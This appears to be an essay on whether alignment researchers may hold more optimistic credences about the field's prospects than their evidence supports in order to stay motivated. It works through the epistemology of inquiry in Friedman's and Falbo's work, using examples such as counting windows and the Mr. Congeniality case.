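# Practical reasons for alignment research and evidence about its prospects: norms of inquiry and norms of belief

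## The optimism dilemma and the proposed way out

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Much of it concerns future artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core*, a post of November 2025, describes the technical problem as designing AGI "that does stuff humans would want it to do". Nobody knows whether the field will solve this problem in time. Its researchers publish estimates of their chances, often low ones, and some also write about how hard it is to keep working after making such an estimate. That difficulty is partly psychological, but it also raises a question that philosophers have argued over since the nineteenth century, which is whether the benefits of a belief can ever justify holding it.

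An alignment researcher might give her own agenda a 10% chance of success. She thinks the problem matters more than anything else she could work on, and she knows of no better approach, but she fears she will quit if she admits the odds are that low. She seems to have two options. She can tell herself that the agenda will probably work and carry on, or she can keep the estimate that the evidence supports and risk drifting into a job where success is more likely but matters less.

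*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* describes the harm that can come from despair and from talking oneself into hope. The post condenses an April 2022 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who held that humanity would very probably not survive the arrival of advanced AI. According to the post, people who see no decent chance of reaching a goal often do nothing at all instead of the thing most likely to help. They give up alignment research and lie in bed depressed, or spend a technology salary on short-term pleasures. People who talk themselves into hope end up predicting AI badly and making silly decisions, because they infer some beliefs from others and an error in one spreads. A researcher who has persuaded herself that her agenda will work may stay on it after the results should have changed her mind, or tell a government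 that the problem is under control.

Researchers' own posts show that some of them feel this pull. *Fighting without hope* describes many people its author knows whose projects have, by their own estimate, a low or very low probability of helping, and who struggle to stay motivated even when they think the work is their best option. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to Yudkowsky, calls his framing demotivating and depressing, and a comment on it mentions a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from constant talk that every plan will fail. More recent posts raise similar doubts. In February 2026, aysja's *Solemn Courage* described writing a book about the danger from AI while doubting whether the book, or its author, could much affect that danger. Two months later, *Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts on the state of AI safety, took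 up the question in its title because its author found it unavoidable, and answered no. But another part of the series observes that the ambitious technical agendas of 2024 have largely not succeeded, so the discouragement has some evidence behind it.

All of this is testimony, some of it second-hand, and it does not show how common the problem is. It also includes counterexamples. *Fighting without hope* describes two people, Bob and Carol, who both give their plans less than a 10% chance of success and both work hard, Bob cheerfully and Carol in frustration. The author has felt like each of them at different times. So low odds do not force anyone to stop, and the dilemma describes a tendency that only some people have.

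### Evidence and the benefits of believing

A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 to 1. The researcher's credence that her agenda will succeed is 0.1. A practical reason is a consideration that favours doing something because of the value or harm involved, such as impact, money, duty or morale. The researcher works better when she is hopeful, which is a practical reason for her to be hopeful. Evidentialism is the view that only evidence bears on what one ought to believe. On this view, her morale has no bearing on whether 0.1 is the right credence.

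The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* opens its history of the debate with an 1877 essay by the mathematician W. K. Clifford. In it, a shipowner suspects that his ship is rickety, but repairs would be expensive, so he suppresses his doubts until he sincerely believes the ship is sound. He sells tickets, and the ship sinks. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths, and says he would be equally guilty had the ship arrived safely, because he formed his belief by stifling his doubts and had no right to it on the evidence he had. John Locke had earlier asked people to proportion their degree of belief to the strength of their evidence, a principle that applies directly to credences. The shipowner's case is uncomfortably close to alignment research, where misplaced confidence can also put other people at risk.

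William James replied to Clifford in 1896 that one may sometimes believe without sufficient evidence. The encyclopedia gives the example of a patient who reads that people are much more likely to survive cancer if they firmly believe they will. It would be prudent for him to believe he will survive, even though neither he nor his doctors have sufficient evidence that he will. The researcher seems to resemble this patient, because optimism keeps her working and her work may help. But the comparison does little to justify her optimism. Suppose her hope keeps her working, and her work raises the agenda's chance of success from 9% to 10%. The effect of her hope is then itself evidence, but it supports a credence of 10%, not 60%. James also limited his permission to choices that cannot be settled on intellectual grounds. Whether a research agenda will work is an empirical question on which evidence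 keeps arriving, so his exception probably does not cover her.

### Three claims about tractability

"Alignment is tractable" can express at least three claims. The first is solvability, the claim that some method would make AI systems of the relevant kind act as intended. The second is timeliness, the claim that people will find such a method before anyone builds a system dangerous enough to need it. The third is marginal value, the claim that one more person's work raises the chance of success.

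People in the field already rely on these distinctions. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike warns that a solvable problem is not yet a solved one, because people still have to do the work. He affirms solvability but does not infer timeliness from it. The same article quotes Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, who thinks that risk is "very elastic to how much people try" and that political will for international coordination and significant investment in safety work could bring existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. Greenblatt's claim is about the whole world's effort. It does not establish the value of one person's career, since the effect of everyone trying could be large even if the effect of any one person trying is very small.

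A researcher can doubt timeliness and still accept marginal value. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 post, guesses that the field is perhaps 10% to 20% done and, given when its author expects superintelligence, not on track to finish in time. It still urges the field to grow faster. These positions are consistent, just as it makes sense to call more firefighters to a house that will probably burn down. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core* considers the technical problem so hard that work on raising human intelligence is a better investment, but still offers advice to people who mean to try. On that view, an extra alignment researcher may help a little but could do more good elsewhere, so marginal value alone does not settle where she should work.

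Some arithmetic, with invented numbers, shows how timeliness and marginal value can part. Let p be the chance that people solve the problem in time if the researcher works on it, and q the chance if she does not. Timeliness concerns the size of p, and marginal value is the difference p − q. Suppose that her agenda has a 10% chance with her and a 9% chance without her, that success on it would be enough by itself, and that the rest of the field has an independent 30% chance. Then

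p = 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.370
q = 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.09 = 0.363

and her work adds 0.7 percentage points. If she becomes more pessimistic and gives everyone else no chance at all, p drops to 0.10, but her contribution rises to a full percentage point. If she gives everyone else a 90% chance, her contribution shrinks to a tenth of a point. Cheerfulness about the field can therefore weaken her reason to stay. *You’re allowed to care about things besides AI safety*, from 2025, mentions an AI safety researcher who is pretty sure that alignment will be solved by default. A person with that credence accepts solvability and timeliness and has, on these assumptions, less reason than a pessimist to think that his own work matters.

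The result reverses if her agenda can only succeed as one part of a larger plan. According to *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, any viable plan will probably need several things to go right together. If the other parts have a joint chance of 30%, her extra percentage point adds 0.3 points to the plan's chance of success, and if they have no chance, it adds nothing. So a low credence in timeliness doesn't determine the marginal value of her work unless she also specifies how that work combines with other people's. It does limit that value, because p − q can never exceed p. If she is certain that no solution exists, she must also believe that her search won't find one.

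People can undervalue or overvalue small gains in probability. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* quotes Yudkowsky's worry that people would lose heart because doubling humanity's chances would only take them from 0% to 0%. Those figures are zero only because of rounding. A move from 0.1% to 0.2% is a gain of one chance in a thousand, which is a great deal when humanity's survival is at stake. A comment under *Fighting without hope* makes the opposite mistake, claiming that a researcher makes more of a difference by moving the odds from 5% to 5.0001% than from 51% to 51.0001%. The first increase is larger relative to its starting point, but both have the same expected value because each adds one chance in a million.

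### The alignment question and the tractability question

Alignment research tries to answer the alignment question, which is how people can make AI systems of a given kind act as intended. An answer would be a method, with grounds for trusting it. The tractability question is how likely someone is to answer the alignment question in time, and how much difference more work would make. An answer to this question is a set of credences.

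The alignment question and the tractability question mostly depend on different evidence. Researchers work on the alignment question by training models, inspecting their internals and trying to prove things about them. Evidence about tractability comes from the pace of past progress, forecasts of AI capabilities and the number of people in the field. For example, *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* compares the person-years of effort that AI safety may need with those that went into steam engines and the Apollo programme, but those figures, even if accurate, don't show how to train a model.

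The two questions are connected because an agenda's success or failure is evidence about how hard the problem is. Anyone who works on the alignment question for long will therefore collect evidence on the tractability question, but she need not keep both open at once. Another commenter on *Fighting without hope* estimates the odds before choosing a task and then almost never thinks about them again until some large piece of news arrives, such as confirmation that the work cannot succeed. This person settles the tractability question for the time being and continues to pursue the alignment question.

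Optimism and pessimism about alignment are answers to the tractability question, but a researcher spends most of her working day on the alignment question. The dilemma arises when she thinks she needs a favourable answer on tractability before she can work on the alignment question. She is then tempted to adjust that answer whenever she has a practical reason to do the work.

### The separation

The proposed way out gives each question its own kind of norm. A norm of inquiry is a norm about how to find things out: which questions to open, how to investigate them and when to stop. Philosophers also call these zetetic norms, from a Greek word for seeking. A norm of belief is a norm about which beliefs or credences to hold, given one's evidence. Domínguez, in *Unzipping the Zetetic Turn*, draws the line in nearly the same place, with zetetic norms for acts of inquiry and epistemic norms for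 beliefs and the forming of beliefs. The separation consists of two claims:

- Practical reasons may govern inquiry into alignment. They may decide which alignment questions a researcher takes up, how she goes about them and how long she stays.
- Evidence alone governs credence about tractability.

Under these rules the researcher keeps her credence at 10%. She continues because the stakes are enormous, she has the right skills, colleagues depend on her, and perhaps because she enjoys the work. Pretending that the number is 60% would not strengthen any of these reasons. She writes 10% in her grant application. If an experiment then goes badly and the evidence supports 4%, she moves to 4% and reconsiders whether her reasons for staying are good enough. The rules allow her credence to affect that decision, since the expected impact of her work depends on it, but they do not allow her to raise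 her credence because she wishes to stay.

This separation differs from the three remedies listed in *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, which are to change your psychology, your beliefs, or your goals. Yudkowsky chose the last and proposed that people aim to raise the log-odds of survival, a measure on which going from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as real progress. The separation leaves the goal unchanged and keeps motives from influencing the belief. It requires researchers to stop treating confidence in success as a condition of working. Some people may need to change their psychology to do that, and the post warns that such changes are hard.

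No published work appears to apply norms of inquiry to optimism about alignment. *Fighting without hope* comes close. It distinguishes a person's estimate of success from her feelings about the plan and from the effort she puts in, but it offers this distinction as help with morale and has no theory of inquiry. The application to alignment therefore has to be built from the philosophical literature, above all the work of Jane Friedman, who does not write about AI. Friedman would not accept the separation of norms of inquiry from norms of belief as it stands, since, as Domínguez reports, she argued in 2020 that both belong to a single domain.

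Her position threatens the separation between norms of inquiry and norms of belief. If good inquiry sometimes requires a researcher to form a belief, or to refrain from forming one, then a practical reason for the inquiry also bears on belief. Suppose the researcher does her best work on alignment only when she ignores new evidence about its prospects. The norms of inquiry would then recommend ignoring that evidence, but the norms of belief might not.

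The separation also requires that people can inquire without optimism. If nobody can seriously try to answer a question that she expects to remain unanswered, the researcher cannot inquire given her 10% estimate, whatever her practical reasons. The examples of Bob and Carol suggest that people can inquire without optimism, but they are only sketches. Whether people can depends both on what inquiry involves and on how they behave when success is unlikely.

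Lastly, a researcher's choice of questions must not bias her beliefs. A person who spends ten years on one agenda reads its papers, befriends its supporters and draws a salary from its funders. Even if she never treats her salary as evidence, she may end up seeing a one-sided sample of the evidence. Colleagues can add to this bias. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* raises the concern that an atmosphere of urgency and impossibility distorts thinking about alignment and makes it harder for people to update their beliefs. When the researcher in that post tells others that alignment will probably be solved by default, they ask whether he is really more than 99% sure and hint that he should keep working on it regardless. This may be sound career advice, since even a small remaining chance of catastrophe can justify a great deal of work, but it gives him no evidence that he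 is wrong about the odds.

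## Friedman's account of inquiry and its conflict with norms of belief

Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, has mostly asked whether people's beliefs are justified. The philosopher Jane Friedman thinks it should also cover how people find things out, which begins before they have a belief to assess. *Zetetic Epistemology* (Friedman, 2020) gives the example of a walk along a waterfront, during which she wonders why everyone puts "S.S." in front of their boat's name. She is busy with her walk and lets the question go. A week later she wins a boat in a contest and has to name it, so she searches online and learns that the letters stand for "steam screw", a kind of steamship. She leaves them out of the name because her boat is a canoe.

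Epistemologists would usually ask whether she had enough evidence for her belief about the letters. Friedman also asks whether she should have been wondering about boat names at all, whether she should have looked the answer up straight away, and whether she had to use the best method available. Considering these questions led Friedman to doubt some standard norms of belief, so her work bears on the separation.

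### From opening a question to settling it

Friedman marks three points in a simple inquiry. At point A, a person opens a question by starting to wonder about it. At B, she starts trying to answer it, and at C, she settles it by arriving at an answer. In the boat example, A is during the walk, B is when she starts searching online, and C is when she finds "steam screw". Between A and B, the question is open although she is not yet trying to answer it.

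Inquiries often don't follow this pattern. A person may open a question and never investigate it, or investigate it for a while and stop because she is bored. Someone may tell her the answer before she starts looking. She can also settle a question without getting it right, by coming to believe a false answer.

The familiar norms of belief apply mainly around C, where they specify when a person's evidence is good enough to believe an answer. Friedman would add norms for everything that comes before. One of her reasons is that there is no sharp line between learning by accident and learning on purpose. Someone who wants to know whether a colleague is at work can run a small experiment by going downstairs and knocking on the colleague's door. It would be strange for epistemology to cover what the person concludes when no one answers but not whether knocking was a good test.

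### Having a question open

A person can understand a question, such as what kind of flower is in front of her, without having it open. She may not care about the answer, or may already know it. To have the question open, she needs what Friedman calls an interrogative attitude, such as curiosity, wondering or deliberation. These attitudes are directed at questions and involve wanting an answer, at least loosely speaking. A person's research agenda is the set of questions towards which she has such attitudes, so most people's research agendas include questions they are idly curious about and everyday ones such as where their lost keys are.

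Friedman (2019) argues in *Inquiry and Belief* that nobody inquires without an attitude of this kind. An actor preparing for a role could follow a detective around and copy everything she does without caring who robbed the bank. Only the detective is inquiring, because only she is trying to find out who did it. Trying to find out need not involve literally wanting to know. Friedman suggests that a detective who investigates how much money her own partner stole may be inquiring even though she would rather not know.

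Open questions also involve suspended judgment, which Friedman elsewhere describes as the "maybe" or "I don't know" option, alongside belief and disbelief. Suspending judgment takes more than lacking a belief, since rocks lack beliefs but don't suspend judgment. Friedman (2017), in *Why Suspend Judging?*, treats it as an attitude towards a question and argues that anyone who inquires into a question suspends judgment about it. Her argument starts from a conflict between inquiring and knowing. Someone who knows she put her keys in her tennis bag, but can't recall it for the moment, may spend twenty minutes wondering where they are. Something has gone wrong in such a case, and it sounds absurd to say "I know who won the election, but I'm curious about who won". Friedman explains the conflict by arguing that curiosity includes suspended judgment, which clashes with the belief that comes with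 knowledge.

She also argues, more tentatively, that anyone who suspends judgment about a question has an inquiring attitude towards it. *Agnosticism, Inquiry, and Unanswerable Questions* (2019) objects that a person may reasonably be agnostic about a question and decide not to inquire into it because she believes no one could find an answer. A researcher who leaves alignment for that reason would be an example. The objection looks sound, but it does not affect the claim that inquirers suspend judgment, which is the claim that matters for people still working on a question.

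### Believing an answer while still asking

Friedman bases a norm on three versions of a story about the fictional detective Inspector Morse, in which a doctor in Oxford has died of a gunshot. In the first, Morse investigates and is curious about who killed her. In the second, he killed her himself, and he questions witnesses and takes notes only to avoid suspicion. In the third, he is innocent, but an old enemy has planted false memories in his mind and false evidence in his flat, so he is convinced that he killed her. The deluded Morse behaves just like the guilty one. Neither is trying to find out who killed the doctor, and if either were curious about it, his state of mind would be confused.

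Friedman concludes that people should not inquire into a question while believing a complete answer to it. A complete answer settles the question, while a partial answer only makes progress on it. If someone asks who in a café is drinking tea, "the person at the corner table" is a partial answer because it leaves open whether anyone else is.

The norm forbids holding a combination of attitudes at the same time, but it does not specify which to give up. It therefore permits double-checking, although a fully rational double-checker puts her belief on hold before reopening the question. It also permits someone who believes an answer to collect more evidence for an unconvinced friend, or to investigate a closely related question. Belief in Friedman's sense does not require certainty.

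She also argues that credences cannot settle questions the way beliefs do. Someone who gives rain a 70% chance can coherently go on wondering whether it will rain.

### Two timelines for one researcher

Friedman's timeline also fits alignment research, which is not among her examples. A researcher might open the alignment question as a student (point A), reach B when she joins a laboratory and starts running experiments, and never reach C.

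The tractability question has its own timeline. She might open it on the same evening as the alignment question, investigate it over a weekend by reading forecasts, and settle it on Sunday with an estimate of 10%, until an important result leads her to reopen it. Her estimate answers how likely success is on her present evidence but leaves open whether people will succeed, and on Friedman's account she can coherently keep wondering about that.

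The norm against believing and inquiring allows a researcher to be either optimistic or pessimistic about alignment. Neither "this will probably work out" nor "this will probably fail" is a complete answer to the question of how to align an AI system, so she may believe either and go on inquiring. Her inquiry does conflict with the belief that some particular method solves the problem. If she is convinced that her own method works, she is no longer inquiring into the alignment question, although she may be inquiring into a related one, such as how to get companies to adopt her method.

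Friedman observes that further inquiry makes no sense once a person discovers that her question rests on a false assumption, as with the question of what colour Thomas Jefferson's Ferrari was. The question of how people can align a certain kind of AI system assumes that they can. A researcher who learned that no method exists would have to drop or change the question, but one who thinks there is a 10% chance that a method exists can keep inquiring.

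### Reasons to search and reasons to be curious

Active investigation takes attention, and people have far more open questions than they can investigate at once. Friedman calls the resulting limit at B a bottleneck. She thinks a complex mix of considerations decides which questions should be investigated, including how valuable an answer would be and how likely the person is to get one. The separation's claim that practical reasons may govern inquiry is therefore most plausible at B.

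Friedman is more cautious about A. She writes in a footnote that if her mother really wants her to look for evidence on some matter, that may well give her a reason to look that has nothing to do with knowledge. It is not clear that it also gives her a reason to be curious. Friedman grants that there seem, at first glance, to be practical or even moral reasons for opening a question, but she suspects the situation is more complicated and does not settle it.

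This caution matters for the researcher who stays in alignment out of duty or for a salary. Such reasons clearly support running experiments. If they support only that, she could end up like the actor who copies the detective, running experiments without trying to answer anything. On Friedman's account, inquiry includes an attitude as well as actions, so practical reasons that support only the actions would not be enough for inquiry.

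The gap is probably narrower for alignment than for the mother's request. The daughter can satisfy her mother by looking. Someone who takes up alignment because lives may depend on it has a reason to want the problem solved, and doing research without trying to solve it would not serve that purpose. She can try to solve it without finding it interesting, much as the detective can try to find out how much her partner stole. A salary that she receives whether or not she makes progress is closer to the mother's request.

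### Counting windows

Friedman (2020) discusses the conflict between inquiry and belief in a longer paper, *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*. In one example, someone in the window business needs to know how many windows the Chrysler Building in Manhattan has. He decides to count them, and stands outside Grand Central Station for an hour, concentrating on the count.

During that hour he could learn a great deal else from what he sees and hears on the street. He could also draw new conclusions from what he already knows, such as what time it is in Shanghai or whether he has jogged more than ten thousand miles in his life. He ignores nearly all of this evidence, because otherwise he would lose count and his inquiry would fail.

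Friedman captures the demand on him in her Zetetic Instrumental Principle, or ZIP, which says that if one wants to figure out a question, one ought to take the necessary means to figuring it out. She sets it against two permissions that, as far as she knows, no epistemologist explicitly denies:

- A person who has excellent evidence for a claim may form the belief that it is true.
- A person who is in a position to come to know something may come to know it.

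The argument then runs as follows.

1. He wants to know the number of windows by a deadline, and from some moment on he will miss it unless he concentrates.
2. By ZIP, he ought to concentrate on counting during that time.
3. He can take in a few sights while he counts, but past a certain point, forming further beliefs about the street would ruin the count.
4. If a person ought to do one thing, he may not do another that is incompatible with it. So he may not form those further beliefs.
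5. He has excellent evidence for them, and by forming them he would gain knowledge. So, by the two permissions, he may form them.

Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other because one set of norms allows exactly what the other forbids. He can still count properly without violating either permission, since nobody has to use a permission. This conflict between the norms will come up in almost any inquiry that takes attention, such as working out one's share of a restaurant bill while people talk at the next table.

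One might reply that he has no evidence about things he isn't attending to. Friedman doubts this, and adds that his stored knowledge would create the conflict anyway. One might also say that the permissions to believe are weak and ZIP outweighs them. She answers that people would then often not be permitted, all things considered, to believe what their excellent evidence supports, which is already far from ordinary epistemology.

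Friedman deliberately keeps the case simple by making the inquiry urgent and leaving no other question to compete for his attention. ZIP also doesn't settle what he should do overall. If the window factory calls to report a welding accident, perhaps he should leave, even though the norms of inquiry require him to keep counting.

The contradiction is serious only if ZIP and the permissions belong to the same domain. There is no problem, for example, when the law allows what etiquette forbids. One might therefore call ZIP a practical norm, because it requires people to take means to their ends. Friedman replies that some epistemologists explain even the duty to follow evidence as a means to knowledge, yet still count it as epistemic. She also compares ZIP with norms against closed-mindedness, which philosophers usually count as epistemic even though a closed-minded person can still acquire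 knowledge.

### Stronger norms, belief states and a weaker ZIP

Many epistemologists think that people are required, not just permitted, to believe what their evidence supports. If so, the man outside Grand Central has to break a norm, because he must neglect either the count or his evidence. Some philosophers find such a requirement too demanding and might treat it as an ideal instead. But then the man would come close to the ideal if he spent the hour watching the crowd and failed completely to count the windows, and he would fall far short of it if he counted perfectly.

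These are norms for forming beliefs. Other norms concern having a belief, and they matter more for alignment because the researcher's credence of 10% is a state she stays in from day to day. ZIP doesn't conflict as directly with these norms, since forming a belief distracts people but already having one need not.

Friedman thinks that this does little to resolve the conflict. It is natural to suppose that people must form certain beliefs because they must have them, and if so, the original conflict returns. If not, the result is still awkward, because the man outside Grand Central is permitted to have beliefs about the crowd that he is not permitted to form. If the norms for belief states are requirements, he must have beliefs that he is not permitted to form, and he breaks those norms by obeying ZIP.

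Another response is to weaken ZIP. Friedman's version has narrow scope, so anyone who wants to answer a question has a duty to take the means to answering it. A wide-scope version would require only that a person either take the means or stop wanting the answer. The man could then comply by losing interest in the windows, and ZIP would no longer simply forbid him to watch the crowd.

It would still forbid him to watch the crowd while wanting to complete the count, but the two permissions allow that combination. Friedman also points out that some people have excellent reason to inquire, or need the answer. Plausibly, they cannot escape the requirement by ceasing to want the answer, so they simply ought to take the means to it, and the original conflict returns. This second reply matters more for alignment, because if the researcher is right that the stakes are enormous and that she is well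 placed to help, she has excellent reason to inquire.

### Four ways out and the case for unity

Friedman considers four ways to deal with the conflict. One is to concede that epistemic norms are incoherent. She finds this hard to accept, because a set of norms that regularly both permits and forbids forming the same belief hardly seems to be a genuine set of norms. Another is to deny that ZIP is a norm of inquiry. But inquiry has a goal, and she does not see how an activity with a goal could lack a norm of roughly this kind.

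Another way to resolve the conflict is to put norms of inquiry and norms of belief in separate domains, so that they can require different things without contradicting each other. Friedman expects readers to find this tempting, and it is the option closest to the separation between inquiry into alignment and credence about its tractability. She instead defends the unity view, on which all norms of inquiry are epistemic norms and vice versa.

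Friedman argues for unity on the grounds that epistemic norms seem to be norms of inquiry, since they tell people how to acquire and manage information. If they do not apply to people as inquirers, it is hard to see what they are for or why anyone should obey them. She admits that this is more of a challenge to her opponents than an argument.

Norms of inquiry seem to be epistemic because they guide people towards knowledge and understanding. Friedman thinks epistemologists who care only about fitting beliefs to evidence are parochial in two ways. They focus on the moment a belief forms and neglect the rest of the effort to know. They also tell people what to do with information that happens to arrive, but not how to get the information they need.

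Friedman does not claim to have proved that the two domains are identical, and says she doesn't know exactly where the boundary of either lies. But her objection to separating them doesn't require them to be identical. Separating them removes the conflict only if they are fairly far apart, and even a close connection between them makes that much separation look unprincipled. Several philosophers have resisted her conclusion, including Falbo, who treats the norms of inquiry as practical in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?* (2023).

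The fourth option, which Friedman prefers, is to deny that the two permissions always hold. People may often believe what their evidence supports, but not always. This option also has a problem. Suppose that a diner who should be working out his share of the bill eavesdrops instead, and learns that a stranger had twenty-eight people over for Thanksgiving. He now knows this, so his belief seems justified, and if it is justified, he was presumably permitted to form it. On Friedman's view he wasn't, so she has to deny either that knowledge implies justification or that justification implies permission. She calls this option bumpy, and presents her preference for it as a leaning that others may not share.

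### What follows for the separation

Friedman rejects the separation if it means that norms of inquiry and norms of belief are two independent domains. But her unity view does not make a salary or a need for morale a reason to believe anything. She counts ZIP as epistemic because it serves the goal of answering a question. Practical reasons enter earlier, by helping to determine which question a person wants to answer. The man outside Grand Central counts windows because of his business, and the counting determines what he attends to and therefore which beliefs he forms.

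His business doesn't affect how well his evidence supports those beliefs. He succeeds by ignoring evidence, and he finishes the hour with fewer beliefs than he could have had. Friedman says explicitly that he doesn't succeed by believing things his evidence doesn't support. She rejects a blanket permission to believe on good evidence, but this doesn't amount to permission to believe on bad evidence. She leaves open whether there is a blanket rule against believing on bad evidence, and notes only that keeping one would take some care. So her argument doesn't support a researcher who has evidence for 10% and talks herself up to 60%.

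Friedman's argument restricts the claim that evidence alone governs credence about tractability. The claim can mean that only evidence should determine the researcher's estimate when she forms one, and the window count gives no reason to doubt this. It can also mean that she should revise her estimate whenever she has evidence that bears on it. Suppose she has a week to finish an experiment, and a long new forecast of AI progress arrives on Monday. If she can finish only by leaving the forecast unread, ZIP requires her to leave it unread. Calling ZIP a practical norm would not change this requirement. Friedman remarks that practical norms would then have considerable influence over what people should believe and when.

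Unlike the man with the windows, who has no opinions about the passers-by he ignores, the researcher already has a credence. If she has heard about a failed experiment that supports 4% but has not stopped to think it through, she remains at 10%, which her evidence no longer supports. This is a minor lapse if it lasts a week, but over ten years it would be much like believing against the evidence. ZIP demands only necessary means, and a researcher can almost certainly spend an afternoon every few months on the tractability question and still do her work, so the need to concentrate excuses only short periods of neglect.

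*Inquiry and Belief* describes another way practical considerations can affect what a person ought to believe. A surgeon should double-check that she is about to operate on the correct arm, because a mistake would be terrible. Friedman assumes, without arguing for it, that if a person ought to inquire into a question, and ought not to inquire into it while believing an answer, then she ought not to believe an answer. So the surgeon should not yet believe that it is the correct arm. By the same reasoning, a researcher who ought to keep investigating whether alignment will be solved by default ought not to believe outright that it will be. Her credence could still be 95%, since a credence leaves the question open. The stakes are a reason for her not to settle the question, but they don't give her a reason to lower that credence.

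As worded, ZIP may allow more than Friedman's examples show. In *The Zetetic*, Falbo imagines a self-conscious scientist who runs better experiments if he believes he is the most adored researcher in the laboratory, although his evidence strongly suggests otherwise. If he could not answer his question without that belief, then under ZIP he ought to adopt it. Similarly, if a researcher could not work on alignment without believing she will succeed, ZIP would recommend the optimism that the separation forbids.

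## Whether the two kinds of norm can be kept apart

Falbo's *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?* gives a fuller version of the self-conscious scientist's story, in a case called Mr. Congeniality. The scientist, Enzo, fell out badly with his colleagues at his last job and worries that his new colleagues dislike him too. In the past, such worries have made him too depressed to do research. His new colleagues have begun to avoid him at lunch and no longer chat to him at the water cooler. At first he ignores this because he needs to concentrate.

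So far Enzo resembles the man counting windows, who also does better by neglecting evidence. Then, through wishful thinking, he comes to believe that everyone in the laboratory thinks he is the friendliest person there. The belief keeps his worries away, gives him confidence and helps his research. In fact he is rude and obnoxious, his colleagues dislike him for it, and he has overwhelming evidence that they do.

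Friedman had discussed a milder case than Enzo's, in which a boss misses a truth but doesn't acquire a false belief. The boss ignores strong evidence that his employees don't love him, because finding out would interfere with his inquiry. According to Falbo, Friedman holds that the boss isn't permitted to find out.

### Why the theory seems to approve of Enzo

The case is aimed at any theory on which all epistemic norms, including the norms of belief, come from what makes inquiry succeed. Friedman's unity view is one such theory. Weaker ones allow that some norms of inquiry are moral or practical. If norms of belief exist to help people answer their questions, then it seems Enzo should have a belief that helps him answer his. But his belief is plainly irrational, so Falbo concludes that at least one norm of belief must have a source other than inquiry.

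Roderick Firth used cases of this kind in 1980 against theories that judge beliefs by the truth or knowledge they lead to. They resemble a familiar objection in ethics, the case of killing one healthy patient so that his organs can save five others. Enzo likewise sacrifices the accuracy of one belief for the sake of many discoveries.

The same thing could happen in alignment research, though Falbo does not discuss it. Suppose a researcher's evidence supports a credence of 10% that people will solve alignment in time. She finds this so discouraging that she cannot work, so she talks herself into believing that they will. Her belief is false, but it gets her back to the laboratory, where she learns a great deal about how to train AI systems. If successful inquiry into the alignment question were the only standard for her beliefs, her optimism would apparently meet it.

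A theory that allows whatever promotes inquiry is more permissive than ZIP, because it could allow her optimism even if a holiday would have worked just as well.

### Replies on behalf of inquiry

A defender of such a theory could reply that Enzo's false belief will mislead him in other inquiries he may pursue, such as whether he is a good person or why his relationships never last beyond the first date. Falbo answers that this depends on what Enzo is curious about. He may not care about either question, and his new confidence may help him with all the questions he does care about.

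This reply works better for the alignment researcher than for Enzo. His popularity is irrelevant to his experiments, but the odds of success affect which experiments she should run and when she should change course. Anyone who cares about the alignment question therefore usually needs an accurate answer to the tractability question. There could be exceptions, such as a researcher who will stay on the same agenda whatever the odds. The reply explains why optimism is usually bad for research, but it gives no reason to call her optimism irrational when it does no harm.

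Another reply is that everyone has a general goal of believing truths, and Enzo's belief conflicts with it. Falbo grants him this goal but denies that it always takes priority. The man counting windows passes up true beliefs about the street because the count matters more to him. If his priorities can justify that, Enzo's can apparently justify one false belief that helps him reach many true ones. A defender could say that a false belief is much worse than a missing one, but unless it is infinitely worse, enough discoveries would still make up for it.

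The philosopher Christoph Kelp answers differently. He holds that inquiry aims at knowledge, and that a belief is justified if it results from an ability to gain knowledge. Wishful thinking is not such an ability, and neither is tossing a coin to decide whether it is snowing. So Enzo's belief is unjustified, no matter how much it helps him.

Falbo accepts that Kelp's account gives the right verdict on Enzo, but she objects that it treats inquiry too much like a game with fixed rules and has little to do with the questions people actually ask. The account assesses a belief by how the person acquired it, much like reliabilism, the older theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Friedman's conflict between counting windows and watching the street would then give no reason to rebuild epistemology around inquiry. This is a serious objection to Kelp's account as a defence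 of that project. It matters less for keeping the two kinds of norm apart, which requires an account on which wishful thinking cannot justify optimism, whether or not that account deserves to be called a theory of inquiry.

Steglich-Petersen, who also bases reasons for belief on inquiry, denies that wanting an answer is enough to give someone a reason to look for it. Jack may badly want to know how many blades of grass are on his lawn and still have no reason to count them. Falbo worries that this approach would let epistemology determine which questions people investigate. The approach also would not remove the problem for alignment, because if the researcher is right about the stakes, she has a reason to inquire whether or not she wants to, and her optimism still helps.

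Beliefs can also be rational without serving any inquiry. In Falbo's example, Giada looks up from her book and comes to believe that a bird has just flown past. She was not wondering about birds and may never use or share the information. Her belief is rational because it fits her evidence. Similarly, someone who has left alignment research and lost all interest in it can still have a credence about its prospects that is too high for her evidence.

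### Norms of inquiry as practical norms

Falbo thinks norms of inquiry are practical norms that happen to concern knowledge. Friedman counts ZIP as epistemic partly because it guides people towards knowledge, but Falbo, following an argument by Arpaly, denies that a goal's subject matter determines what kind of norm governs its pursuit. For example, Lee wants a lush vegetable garden, so she has reason to water her plants, but this reason doesn't belong to a special domain of horticultural norms. She is taking the means to an end, as people do in other practical activities, and so is the man counting windows.

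Horowitz gives a related example. People inquire better when they are not hungry, so if a norm is epistemic whenever following it leads to knowledge, there is an epistemic norm that hungry inquirers should eat a sandwich, which seems absurd. Domínguez cites Singer and Aronowitz, who accept this conclusion and argue that there can be epistemic reasons to eat sandwiches.

Kelp's account suggests a way to distinguish inquiry from gardening. People can water plants for many reasons, but nobody can inquire without trying to find something out. Kelp thinks that an activity with a built-in aim has its own norms, as chess does. The rules of chess don't require a player to eat, even when lunch would improve her game. Falbo replies that, by this reasoning, baseball and Pokémon would each have their own normative domain. She adds that people designed the rules of chess, whereas inquiry is a natural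 social practice whose norms might well cover food. American schools, for instance, follow standards for pupils' meals partly because well-fed children learn better.

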